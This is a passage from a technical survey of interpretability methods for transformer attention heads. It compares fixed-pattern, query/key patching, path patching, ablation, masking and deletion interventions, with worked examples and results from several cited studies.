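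For an existing model, the more relevant result is the loss of accuracy without retraining. In Qwen3-4B, a language model with 1,152 heads, fixing the patterns of 10%, 20% and 30% of the heads lowered average accuracy on five tasks by 0.4, 1.8 and 4.8 percentage points. Selecting the heads by KL divergence instead lowered it by 3.3, 12.1 and 12.4 points. Many heads in a trained model evidently don't need input-specific patterns for these tasks, but the loss grows faster than the number of heads fixed.

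### Removing the same heads

Removing a head should do more harm than fixing its pattern if the head needs the current input's values but doesn't need to choose among them. Li, Tai and colleagues compared the two interventions at the midpoint of training in three runs with different random seeds, using the same low-variance heads each time. Fixing a quarter of the heads raised the final perplexity by 0.66%, while removing them raised it by 0.81%. With half of the heads, the increases were 2.50% and 3.03%. The fixed heads were therefore still useful, but after 2,500 more updates the rest of the model had made up for most of what the removed heads supplied.

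The result reversed when the team chose the heads to remove differently. In a later experiment, they intervened after 5,000 updates and trained for another 2,500. Fixing the low-variance heads raised perplexity by 1.6%, and removing them raised it by 2.0%. Removing the heads whose output the loss was least sensitive to raised it by only 1.3%. The two selections shared about 20 of their 36 heads, compared with nine expected by chance. Low variance in a head's pattern is therefore a sign that the model can do without the head's choice of sources, but only a rough guide to whether it can do without the head entirely.

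They measured the immediate effect of removal on a recall task, in which a model must give the values paired with earlier keys. The model had trained on sequences with eight pairs. On sequences with 32 pairs, it scored 47% with ordinary attention, 49% with the low-variance heads fixed and 61% with the same heads removed. These heads were clearly unnecessary for this task. The exact differences may not mean much, since they come from one model whose score with ordinary attention varied between 45% and 62% over the next 500 updates.

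The result was different when the heads stayed fixed or absent throughout training on the recall task. On 64 pairs, models with fixed heads averaged 54%, compared with 29% for models without those heads and 26% for ordinary attention. But on longer texts with only eight pairs, the models without the heads did slightly better than those with fixed ones. Retained heads can thus become useful during training even if the model could have done without them at the start.

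### Averaging by token instead of position

An average over positions blurs any head that looks for a particular word, because the word appears in different places. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, average by token type instead. A token type is an entry in the vocabulary, so all occurrences of "was" share one. For each head, they measure the average attention from one type to another when both are present, and the average value μₜ that the head reads from type t. On a new text, they rescale the average attention over the types present to get weights Âₜ, and replace the head's output with

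ẑ = sum of Âₜμₜ over the types in the text.

This mean-field replacement changes both the pattern and the values. It keeps which tokens the text contains but not their order, and each token contributes the same average value wherever it appears. It is therefore less drastic than mean ablation of the output and more drastic than applying an average pattern to the current values.

Adler and colleagues applied it to every head at once in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, on four kinds of prompt. Induction prompts repeat part of a random token sequence, so the model can copy what came next the first time. Few-shot prompts give five examples of a task, such as "hot:cold", and a new input. Natural prompts are web text, and random prompts are random tokens with no repetition. The routing and value columns in this table divide the outputs' deviation from the mean field. This deviation is one minus the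 cosine similarity, averaged over heads.

| Model and prompts | Increase in loss (nats) | Routing part | Value part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, induction | 9.19 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2, few-shot | 9.90 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, natural | 2.36 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2, random | −0.82 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Gemma, induction | 14.01 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Gemma, few-shot | 18.02 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Gemma, natural | 2.36 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
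| Gemma, random | 2.00 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

An increase of 9.19 nats means the probability of the right token typically falls by a factor of almost 10,000. The same replacement on random text slightly lowers GPT-2's loss. A test on ordinary text alone would greatly understate how much these models rely on context when the answer depends on it.

The loss figures don't show whether the patterns or the values were responsible, because the replacement changes both. To separate them, Adler and colleagues split the difference between a head's actual output and its mean-field output:

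z − ẑ = Σ(Aₜ − Âₜ)vₜ + Σ Âₜ(vₜ − μₜ),

where Aₜ is the actual attention to type t and vₜ is the value that the head reads from it in this text. The first sum is the routing term and the second is the value term. They call these the covariance and contextualization terms. Since the routing term uses the current values, it also includes the interaction between weights and values. It is exactly what would be lost by fixing the weights at Âₜ and keeping the current values.

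Routing is the larger part in every row, but its size is a poor measure of how much a model depends on choosing its sources. It is large even on random prompts, whose token combinations are unlike those in the text used for the averages. For Gemma, the loss rises by 18 nats on few-shot prompts and 2 on random ones, yet the routing part is smaller on the few-shot prompts. In all the other rows, the value part is higher than on random prompts. The split describes changes in the direction of head outputs, not in loss, so measuring how much loss comes from routing would require fixing the attention weights, keeping the current values and measuring the loss again.

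The kind of average matters for individual heads. Adler and colleagues found that routing accounts for most of the deviation in GPT-2's induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and read what followed it. A previous-token head also departs strongly from the token-based average on any single text, but a position-based average would describe it perfectly. Another GPT-2 head attends widely and mainly writes the absolute positions of the tokens it reads. The token-based average can't supply those positions, but a fixed pattern applied to the current values would probably preserve much of that information.

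Reliance on context-specific attention also grows during training. In three sizes of the Pythia language model, mean-field replacement had almost no effect on the loss for the first 100 or so training steps. Its effect then grew sharply around the time induction heads form. Li, Tai and colleagues saw a similar trend with fixed patterns. Fixing a quarter of the heads immediately worsened performance by 2.7% a quarter of the way through training and by 8.0% at the end.

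### Uniform patterns and the choice of prompts

Whether a model tolerates a uniform pattern can depend entirely on the test prompts. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to judge whether strings of brackets were balanced. Every training string was either properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. A content-averaging head is enough for counting, because if an opening bracket has the value +1 and a closing one −1, the average over the string is zero exactly when the numbers match.

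Giving every head a uniform pattern lowered accuracy on strings like those in training by only 0.6% on average. The team then tested strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((", which only the nesting rule rejects. On these strings, uniform attention substantially lowered accuracy in models with heads that attended to nesting violations, but substantially raised it in models with heads that attended to the other brackets, so those patterns had been interfering with the nesting rule. Across models, the effects on the two kinds of string were only weakly correlated, at 0.24.

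Similar caution applies to Garg and Beck's result. They trained small attention-only models to continue number sequences, corrupted some of the numbers, and gave 4, 6 or all 8 heads in one layer a uniform attention pattern. Accuracy stayed close to normal when averaged over layers. But the other layers could still attend selectively, and the average could hide a layer where the pattern mattered.

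### Why a diffuse head may tolerate a fixed pattern but not removal

Write each value in a text as vᵢ = c + uᵢ, where c is the average value across the sources and uᵢ is what sets source i apart. Since the weights of any valid pattern p sum to one, the head's weighted sum is

Σpᵢvᵢ = c + Σpᵢuᵢ.

Fixing the pattern has no effect on c, which might encode the text's language or topic. Zero ablation deletes c, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over other texts. In the content-averaging head, c is the entire output.

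A fixed pattern can change only the second part, by Σ(āᵢ − aᵢ)uᵢ. If the changes in weight are unrelated to the values, the expected squared change is about the variance of the uᵢ times the sum of the squared weight changes. That sum is small in a diffuse head. For the reweighting head it is 0.0025, so unrelated changes would typically move the output by 0.05. The actual change is 0.5, ten times as large, because all the weight changes move the output in the same direction, as they do in a pattern patch. Fixing a diffuse head's pattern therefore changes its output little unless its weights shift systematically towards particular values.

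On this argument, a diffuse head can be necessary even if it doesn't matter which positions it attends to, but the argument doesn't show that such heads are common. If fixing the patterns of diffuse heads did as much immediate damage as fixing those of focused heads in the same layers, reweighting would be more common than the argument assumes. If mean ablation of the diffuse heads did no more damage than fixing their patterns, the model would not need this input's values from them either. The recall experiment is an example, since immediate removal did no harm.

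A direct test would compare an average pattern with mean ablation on the same diffuse heads in a trained model, with no further training. Some prompts should depend on a property of the whole text, such as its topic or a count, and others should require finding one particular item. If the argument is right, the average pattern should do little damage on the whole-text prompts and mean ablation should do more, provided that no other component supplies the same information.

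## Patching queries and keys, and freezing later patterns

Replacing a head's attention pattern with an average one tests whether its attention has to depend on the input, but not what in the input determines it. The attention weights are computed from queries and keys, so an experimenter can patch these instead of the pattern, then look for the earlier heads that supply them.

### From scores to weights

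A query patch replaces the query q at the head's reading position with the query from another run. The model recomputes the scores sᵢ at that position, and the head applies the resulting pattern to the current values. A key patch replaces kᵢ at one or more source positions. At a single reading position, this changes only the scores of those sources. But the head reads the same keys from every later position, so its patterns there can change too.

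The derivative of the softmax gives the effect of a small change in one score:

∂aᵢ/∂sⱼ = aᵢ(1[i = j] − aⱼ),

where 1[i = j] is 1 if i and j are the same source and 0 otherwise. A weight therefore responds to its own score at the rate aᵢ(1 − aᵢ), which is close to zero when the weight is near 0 or near 1.

When attention is uniform over 100 sources, the derivative of a source's weight with respect to its own score is 0.0099. Raising one score by 1 increases that source's weight only from 0.010 to 0.027.

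Small changes to many scores can move the output far more than a change of similar size to a single score, which barely affects it. If every source in half A of the reweighting head scores ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than every source in half B, each A source gets three times the weight of each B source. This is the head's clean pattern, with weights of 0.015 and 0.005. Reversing the gap gives the corrupted pattern and moves the output from +0.5 to −0.5.

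The same derivative gives the change in the head's weighted sum z. If each score changes by a small amount δᵢ, then z changes by approximately

a₁(v₁ − z)δ₁ + … + aₙ(vₙ − z)δₙ.

This is the attention-weighted covariance, across sources, between the values and the score changes. Adding the same amount to every score has no effect. In a diffuse head, the output changes substantially only if scores tend to rise where the values are high and fall where they are low, or the reverse.

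Patching keys one position at a time can therefore miss a diffuse head. Suppose the reweighting head's query stays the same and its keys change, lowering every A score by 1.1 and raising every B score by 1.1. Patching a single A key lowers the output by 0.005 and patching a single B key lowers it by 0.015, but patching all 100 keys together lowers it by 1.

### When queries and keys change together

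A query patch can have a large effect even if the head's pattern is the same on both prompts. For example, suppose a seventh head has the reweighting head's values on both prompts, +1 in half A and −1 in half B. For simplicity, its query and keys are single numbers. On the clean prompt, the query is 0.55 and the keys are +1 in A and −1 in B. On the corrupted prompt, the query and all the keys change sign, so every query-key product stays the same.

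| Query | Keys | Score gap, A minus B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| Corrupted | Clean | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Clean | Corrupted | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | +1.1 | +0.5 |

Patching the pattern has no effect because the two patterns are identical, and patching the output has no effect either. Patching only the query or only the keys reverses the attention weights and lowers the output by 1.

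This could easily happen in a head that looks up a named item in a list. Suppose one prompt asks about Ann, who is second in its list, and the other asks about Bob, who is second in a reordered list of the same people. The head attends to the second entry in both prompts. Patching the query from Bob's prompt into Ann's makes the head attend to Bob's entry in Ann's list, which is in a different position.

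An effect from patching the query shows that the pattern depends on the query, but not that the head carries any difference between the two prompts. Patching the query and all the keys together is equivalent to patching the pattern, so comparing the query patch, the key patch and the combined patch shows whether the query and key changes cancel.

### Gradient estimates and the softmax

Attribution patching relies on gradients, so it treats the softmax as a straight line. How well this works depends on where the weights start and end:

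| Change in the scores | True change in output | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Selector: a gap of 10 between its two candidate sources reverses | −2.00 | −0.002 |
| Reweighting head: a gap of 1.1 between its halves reverses | −1.00 | −0.82 |
| Uniform head over 100 sources: one score rises by 5 | +0.59 | +0.05 |

In the selector, the score gap of 10 gives one source almost all the weight, so the softmax is saturated. A small change in score has almost no effect, so the gradient is near zero even though a large change would redirect the head. The reweighting head's scores stay in the range where the softmax responds fairly evenly, so the estimate is only 18% too small. In the third row, the source that gains weight has a value of 1 and the rest have 0. The estimate fails there because the head is diffuse on the first prompt but focused on the second, so diffuse attention in the clean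 run doesn't guarantee a good estimate.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found this failure when they compared estimated and true effects in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, on a pair of prompts about which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in. The estimates ranked many important components far too low, especially queries and keys. Many of these components changed the attention weights a great deal when patched.

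Their correction computes the softmax exactly and uses gradients only for what follows. For each query, they combine the corrupted query with the clean keys, compute the new attention weights, and multiply the change in weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In all three rows of the table, this would give the true change in the head's output, because the output is linear in the weights, though errors can still arise in later layers.

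Keys need one more step, since each key patch produces its own new pattern at every later position. Computing all these patterns separately would take a number of operations proportional to the cube of the text length. However, changing one key moves a pattern in a known direction. If the weight of source t goes from aₜ to aₜ′, the whole pattern changes by

a′ − a = (aₜ′ − aₜ)/(1 − aₜ) × (eₜ − a),

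where eₜ is the pattern that puts all its weight on source t. This follows because the other weights keep their proportions, and it reduces the cost to the square of the text length. Correcting all queries and keys then takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model.

Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to shortlist components, then actually patch those components. This removes false positives, but a component with an estimate near zero may be left out. The correction doesn't help with the reweighting head's 100 keys, because their individual effects really are small. It also treats each patch separately. For the seventh head, it would predict a fall of 1 from the query and a combined fall of about 1 from the keys, although patching the query and keys together changes nothing.

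### Tracing queries, keys and values to earlier heads

A query patch shows that something in the query matters, but not which earlier component put it there. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to answer this while mapping the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. The method tests one sending head's influence on one input of a receiving head:

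1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
2. Set up another run on the original prompt. Replace the sending head's output with its output from the altered prompt, and freeze every other head's output at its original value.
3. Carry out this run, letting the feed-forward layers recompute.
4. Save the query, keys or values that the receiving head would now compute.
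5. Run the original prompt once more, replacing only that input with the saved version, and measure the change in logit difference.

Freezing the other heads in step 2 excludes indirect routes, in which the sender changes a third head that then changes the receiver. Everything after the receiver responds normally in step 5. Wang and colleagues averaged the results over more than 200 prompt pairs and worked backwards from the output:

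| Receiving heads | Input patched | Sending heads found |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Queries | Four S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Values | Two duplicate-token heads, two induction heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Keys | Three heads with less distinct patterns |
| S-inhibition heads | Queries | None with a significant effect |
| Induction heads | Keys | Two previous-token heads |
| Induction heads | Queries | None with a significant effect |

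In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads receive the position of the repeated name through their values. Their output then enters the queries of the name movers, which makes the name movers attend less to that name. When the team patched the paths from all four S-inhibition heads into those queries, the name movers attended more to the first occurrence of the repeated name and less to the right answer.

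They also separated two signals in the S-inhibition heads' outputs, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. They replaced these outputs with outputs from prompts in which one or both signals pointed to the other name. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 with the name signal reversed, to −0.99 with the position signal reversed, and to −3.16 with both reversed. Reversing the position signal had the larger effect, and the effect of reversing both was nearly the sum of the separate effects.

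The search didn't cover the name movers' keys or values. The team reasoned that the values mostly copy the token, and that the keys at the correct name probably hold little information about the task because that name comes early in the sentence.

One of the heads found through the S-inhibition heads' keys gave less than 0.1 of its attention to any token other than the start-of-text marker. Among those other tokens, the one after the first occurrence of the repeated name got the most weight. A search for sharp attention patterns would probably have missed this head.

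If the receiving head is diffuse, the choice of positions matters as well. A sender that changes the receiver's query can shift all its scores at once, but one that writes at a single source position changes only one key, which has an effect of 0.005 or 0.015 in the reweighting head. Path patching into a diffuse head's keys should therefore cover all relevant source positions together.

### Greater-than in GPT-2 small

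Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) used path patching in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* on a task where most of the information travels through the values. GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. They scored the model by the total probability it gave to valid two-digit endings minus the total it gave to invalid ones, and the score averaged 81.7%. They made the corrupted prompts by changing the last two digits of the start year to 01, so that almost any ending would be valid.

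In their circuit, seven attention heads read the start year and pass it to the feed-forward layers near the end of the model, which raise the probability of later years. They gave these components their normal inputs along the circuit's own connections and fed the rest of the model from the corrupted prompts. The score was still 72.7%. When they instead corrupted the circuit and left the rest intact, it fell to −36.6%.

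They then asked which inputs to the seven heads mattered. Replacing the queries and keys with those from the 01 prompts reduced performance by 15% relative to this partial circuit, while replacing the values disrupted it entirely.

The heads attend to the last two digits of the start year on both kinds of prompt, so they still attend to the right place when their queries and keys are corrupted. The 15% loss arises because the strength of this attention varies with the year and is rather low for 01. Corrupted values, however, contain the wrong year. The result doesn't show that these heads could read from anywhere, because the right place to read is nearly the same on both prompts, as it would be for any head whose attention is fixed by the sentence's form.

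A head that averages content would respond in the same way, so a large difference between the two kinds of patch is not evidence that a head is focused.

### Keys shared between heads

Heads that share values also share keys, but each has its own queries. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the vision-language model in which Gandikota and colleagues found the binding heads, each layer has 32 heads but only eight sets of keys, so four heads share each set. Overwriting a key would change what all four heads attend to, so the experimenter couldn't tell which of them caused the effect.

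Gandikota and colleagues leave the shared keys unchanged and replace only the chosen head's scores for the image. They compute these from the head's query in the current run and the image keys from the other run, then pass them to the softmax with the head's original text scores. The values and the other three heads stay the same. Query patches don't need this workaround. The team replaces the query after the model has encoded position in it, which is safe because the two prompts line up token by token.

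They chose image pairs in which each patch should lead to a different answer. Suppose the current image shows a star, a heart, a circle and a plus in panels 1 to 4, and the question asks for the letter in the star. The other image shows a plus, a circle, a heart and a star, and its question asks about the heart. The patches should then have these effects:

| Patch at the word for the shape | What the heads should match | Panel read | Predicted answer given |
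|---|---|---|---|
| None | Star, in the current image | 1 | – |
| Queries of eight heads | Heart, in the current image | 2 | 81.0% |
| Image keys of eight heads | Star, as placed in the other image | 4 | 83.1% |
| Both | Heart, as placed in the other image | 3 | 95.0% |

The model always reads the letter from the current image. The queries therefore encode the request, the keys encode the layout, and the heads combine the two to pick a panel. Most of the patched heads were among the 16 binding heads.

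The team had to choose image pairs that avoided the kind of cancellation seen in the seventh head. If the heart in one image were in the same panel as the star in the other, patching the queries and keys together would leave the answer unchanged, although either patch alone could change it. The team therefore kept only pairs in which each possible outcome gave a different letter.

The key patch also suits heads that spread their attention over a region. Each image takes up 576 tokens, or 144 per panel, and the patch replaces the scores for all of them at once. Replacing one image key at a time could have missed a head that attends evenly across a panel.

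### Explaining scores by pairs of features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Anthropic that breaks an attention score into parts without a second prompt. The method uses sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, plus a constant and a remainder that the features don't capture. Since the score is the dot product of a query computed at the reading position and a key computed at the source, it is the sum of the contributions of every pair of features (fⱼ, gₖ), with fⱼ from the reading position and gₖ from the source, plus terms for the constants and remainders. Sorting the pairs by the size of their contributions shows which features drove the score.

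For example, Claude Haiku 3.5 completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier method treated the attention patterns as fixed, so it could show that information moved from "Sally" to the end of the text but not why the heads attended to "Sally". The new method showed that the relevant heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles.

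The team tested this by reducing the "name of aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" only where it entered the attention scores of the chosen heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt. Unlike a full key patch, this leaves the rest of the key at "Sally" unchanged.

In another example, a model is asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend more strongly when the colour fits the object, and others attend more strongly when it doesn't. The features for "yellow" and "banana" raise the attention scores of the first group and lower those of the second, while "red" and "banana" do the opposite. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

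Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the method explains scores, not patterns, because a weight also depends on the scores of the competing sources. This limitation is particularly serious for diffuse heads. Suppose every source of the reweighting head gets 5 points from one pair of features, and a second pair adds 0.55 in half A and subtracts 0.55 in half B. Sorting the pairs by size ranks the first pair highest at every source, but that pair has no effect on the weights, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax. The second pair produces the whole pattern. Subtracting each pair's average contribution across the sources before sorting would rank the second pair first.

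### Freezing the patterns of later heads

The interventions so far change a head's own pattern or the inputs to it, but an experimenter can also choose how to treat later heads. Ablating a head changes the residual stream, so later heads compute new queries, keys and values. Their patterns may shift as a result, which may account for part of the measured effect.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) distinguish two forms of ablation. In a full ablation, they set a head's output to zero and recompute everything after it. In a pattern-preserving ablation, they run the intact model and record every head's attention patterns. They then run it again with the chosen head's output set to zero, forcing the other heads to use their recorded patterns. Later heads can still read different values, but they can't attend to different positions.

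Suppose a content-averaging head adds its output of 0.5 directly to the logit difference and also sets the query of a later reweighting head. When the later head receives 0.5, it has its clean pattern and adds another 0.5. When it receives 0, its pattern is uniform and it adds nothing.

| Intervention on the earlier head | First head's contribution | Later head's contribution | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
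| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| Full ablation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pattern-preserving ablation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pattern patch from the corrupted run | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

As before, a pattern patch has no effect on the content-averaging head. Pattern-preserving ablation halves the measured effect because it blocks the route through the later head's query. If the earlier head had no direct effect on the logits, pattern-preserving ablation would make that head look unnecessary.

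If the patterns in the indirect object circuit were frozen, the name movers would keep attending to the right name after an S-inhibition head was removed, so most of that head's importance would probably not show up in the results. The previous-token heads would also seem less important than they are, because they act through the induction heads' keys.

Gandikota and colleagues tested one such route with a more selective freeze. They patched the binding heads to make the model read a different panel, but froze the queries of the later image-reading heads at their original values. The model still gave its original answer in 98.4% of cases, so the patch acted almost entirely through those queries.

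Freezing patterns can also make a head look more important, because it prevents other heads from compensating. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of all heads to stop the model repeating "Sally". When they froze the patterns of the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that some later heads normally start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop.

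In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) ablated heads one at a time and measured how well each model's word probabilities then predicted human reading times. They report results for pattern-preserving ablation and state that full and pattern-preserving ablation "yield similar results", but give no figures for the comparison.

Some of this agreement was inevitable. One of their five models had a single attention layer, so there were no later patterns to freeze and the two ablations were identical. They are also identical for heads in the last layer of any model, so in the two-layer model freezing could matter only for heads in the first layer. The agreement is more informative for the other three models, which were deeper and had up to 410 million parameters. But a fit to reading times averages over many words, and few of them may depend on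 one head changing where another attends. The two ablations should differ much more on a task like indirect object identification, where the circuit relies on this effect.

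## Breaking a head's output down by source position

Patching queries and keys shows what determines a head's attention pattern, but not which positions supplied the information the head wrote. To find those positions, an experimenter can split the head's output by source position.

The split is exact because the head's weighted sum z is the sum of a contribution aᵢvᵢ from each source i. The contributions still add up after the output projection, which multiplies each of them by the same matrix. However, the split treats the attention weights as fixed, whereas changing one source's key would also change the weights of all the others.

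### Three ways to rank sources

The simplest way to rank source positions is by the weight aᵢ. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that what a source adds depends on both this weight and the length of the vector it multiplies. Taking both into account, they found that BERT draws little from special tokens, contrary to earlier studies.

A third ranking projects each contribution onto the direction in the residual stream that favours the right answer. This keeps the sign, so it separates sources that help from sources that hurt. Here is an invented head with four sources:

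| Source | Weight | Length of value | Value along answer direction | Size of contribution | Contribution to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-of-text marker | 0.60 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.06 | +0.06 |
| Topic word | 0.20 | 3 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Right name | 0.15 | 2 | +2 | 0.30 | +0.30 |
| Wrong name | 0.05 | 5 | −4 | 0.25 | −0.20 |

The marker ranks first by attention weight, the topic word by the size of its contribution, and the right name by projection. Projection is the best guide to a source's direct effect on the logits, but it gives the topic word a score of zero even if a later head's query depends on that word, as the name movers' queries depend on the S-inhibition heads. Ranking by size would pick out the topic word, but it ignores direction, and large contributions can cancel.

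In the content-averaging head, every source has the same weight and contribution size, so only projection separates the 75 helpful sources from the 25 harmful ones. In the reweighting head, ranking sources by weight, contribution size or projection puts half A first.

### Deletion and masking

Ranking only describes the head. To test a set of sources S, the experimenter has to remove it. Let m be the total weight on S, and let vS and vR be the weighted average values that the head reads from S and from the remaining sources. Then

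z = m vS + (1 − m) vR.

Deletion sets the values in S to zero and keeps all the weights. The first term disappears, so the output changes by

−m vS.

Masking sets the scores of S to minus infinity before the softmax. The remaining weights grow by a factor of 1/(1 − m) so that they again sum to one, and the output becomes vR. The change is

vR − z = m(vR − vS).

Masking therefore does what deletion does and then adds m vR, because the head reads the remaining sources more strongly.

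Suppose every value contains the same component c. Deletion then removes mc from the output, while masking leaves c unchanged because it appears in both vR and vS and cancels. A third method replaces the values in S with an average v̄ taken over other texts, which changes the output by m(v̄ − vS). The three methods therefore replace vS with zero, the average of the remaining sources, and an average from other texts, respectively.

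Here is how far each example head's output falls on the clean prompt when the experimenter removes its largest positive contributor:

| Head | Deletion | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | 1 | 2 |
| Constant | 0.02 | 0 |
| Content-averaging | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Reweighting | 0.015 | 0.008 |

The selector's result under masking depends on which source has the next-highest score. Softmax gives every source some weight, so when the top source is masked, almost all the attention shifts to the next-highest one. If that is the −1 source, the output goes from +1 to −1.

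Masking one or even 99 of the constant head's sources doesn't change its output, but deleting 99 would lower it from 2 to 0.02.

Masking a large group of positions can change the output more than deleting it does. In the reweighting head, half A has three quarters of the weight and values of +1. Deleting it lowers the output by 0.75, from 0.5 to −0.25. Masking it leaves only half B, whose values are all −1, so the output falls by 1.5, from 0.5 to −1. Half of that fall comes from losing A and the other half from B's weight quadrupling.

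### Attention sinks

Masking also has a larger effect than deletion when the removed source has a value near zero. Suppose a sink has 90% of the weight and a value of 0, while the other sources have an average value of 1, so the head's output is 0.1. Deleting the sink's contribution leaves the output at 0.1, but masking the sink raises it to 1 because the other sources then get all the weight.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found sinks of this kind in image models. In DINOv2-G, one group of sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones. Zeroing these values changed the model's final image representations little, but removing attention to the sinks changed them much more. A second group had values of ordinary length and wrote nearly the same vector at every position. Zeroing this group's values and removing attention to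 it both had large effects. Replacing a sink's value with the head's average sink value, or with a sink value from another image, did much less damage than replacing it with an ordinary value. Much of what these sinks write is therefore the same for every image, like the output of the constant head.

The formulas predict the change in one head's output, which may be a poor guide to the change in the model's behaviour. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, compared masking with value zeroing in π0.5, a robot-control model that reads camera images and a written instruction and produces 50 action steps at a time. They removed the marker at the start of the input, which fits the usual description of a sink. In one early layer, the marker received 78% of the attention from the action positions, and its value vector had a length of 0.73, compared with a median of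 12.5 for image tokens.

To measure the local change, they held the queries, keys and values fixed and calculated how far each intervention would move the attention layers' output. They left out the 3% of reading positions where a head put almost all its weight on the marker, because rescaling is unstable there. To measure the final change, they applied each intervention and compared the resulting actions with the original ones from 15 starting states.

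| Intervention on the start marker | Average local change | Median change in final actions | Successes in 250 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 107 |
| Masking | 5.67 | 0.036 | 116 |
| Zeroing the value | 2.96 | 0.238 | 140 |
| Value from another scene | – | 0.003 | 107 |

Masking made almost twice the local change that zeroing did but, in the median, less than a sixth of the change to the final actions. Its effect on the final actions was smaller in all 15 starting states. The local measurements rule out the explanation that rescaling restores the lost contribution from the other sources, since masking would then have made the smaller local change. Zheng and colleagues don't know how the two changes spread through the later layers. Some of masking's larger local change may lie in directions that don't affect those layers.

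The last row of the table shows that the marker's value barely depends on the scene. The model's actions depend on this near-constant value being present, but removing it improved performance. In a second run, zeroing it raised successes from 114 to 129. Repeated runs of the same policy differ on roughly a tenth of attempts, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The same study has another case where the size of a change didn't predict the damage. The team replaced the values of two action positions with those from another scene, keeping their original lengths. When these were the first and last positions, two of the three replacement scenes moved the executed actions by about 0.016 and lowered success by 7.2 and 3.2 percentage points. Replacing two positions near the start moved the actions by only 0.006 but lowered success by 28.4 points. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because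 the robot replans after five actions and never executes the last one.

### Why single-source scans miss diffuse effects

A common search method removes one source at a time and keeps those with a large effect. The content-averaging head contributes 0.5 in total, but removing any single source changes its output by at most 0.01, so a threshold of 0.05 would miss every source.

Under deletion, the small effects add up correctly within the head. For example, 75 falls of 0.01 and 25 rises of 0.01 give a net fall of 0.5. An experimenter could add the signed effects instead of discarding those below a threshold. But the sum may not match the effect on the model's answer, because later components can respond to a group of changes without responding to any one of them alone.

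Adding up the effects of masking doesn't work even within the head. Masking a single source with weight a and value v changes the output by

(z − v) × a/(1 − a).

If all the weights are equal, these changes sum to zero however much the task depends on the head, because the values' deviations from their average sum to zero. In the content-averaging head, masking any one of the 75 helpful sources lowers the output by about 0.005, and masking any one of the 25 harmful ones raises it by about 0.015, so the changes cancel.

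### Groups, cumulative curves and random controls

The remedy is to remove sources in groups. An experimenter can group sources by their role in the text, such as all the opening brackets or all the tokens of one sentence, or rank them and remove increasing numbers from the top. Plotting the output against the number removed gives a cumulative curve.

Such a curve needs a comparison with random sets of the same size. The table gives the content-averaging head's output after removing its most helpful sources and, on average, after removing random ones:

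| Sources removed | Deletion, most helpful first | Deletion, random | Masking, most helpful first | Masking, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 75 | −0.25 | 0.125 | −1 | 0.50 |

Deleting random sources lowers the output because the head reads less in total. Masking random sources doesn't change the output on average, because a random sample of the values has the same average as the full set. The gap between the ranked and random curves shows how much the choice of sources matters.

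If the weights are unequal, the random sets should also match the removed group's total weight. Half A of the reweighting head has 0.75 of the weight, but 50 sources drawn at random have 0.5 on average. So even if every value were the same, deleting half A would tend to have a larger effect than deleting a random half.

Ranking sources by projection risks circular reasoning, because it selects them by the same outcome that the experiment then measures. For example, suppose a head attends equally to 100 positions, 50 with a value of +1 and 50 with a value of −1, scattered at random. The head outputs 0 and contributes nothing to the task, yet deleting its 50 "most helpful" sources lowers the output by 0.5. To avoid this, the experimenter can define the group by a feature of the text, or choose the kind of token using one set of prompts and test it on another.

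### Choosing the readers and layers

When masking a source, the experimenter must also choose which later positions can no longer attend to it. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied how irrelevant images mislead Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. They collected 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly with one image but incorrectly when five irrelevant images were added, and 4,118 that it answered correctly both times. They then masked different connections in layers 9 to 17.

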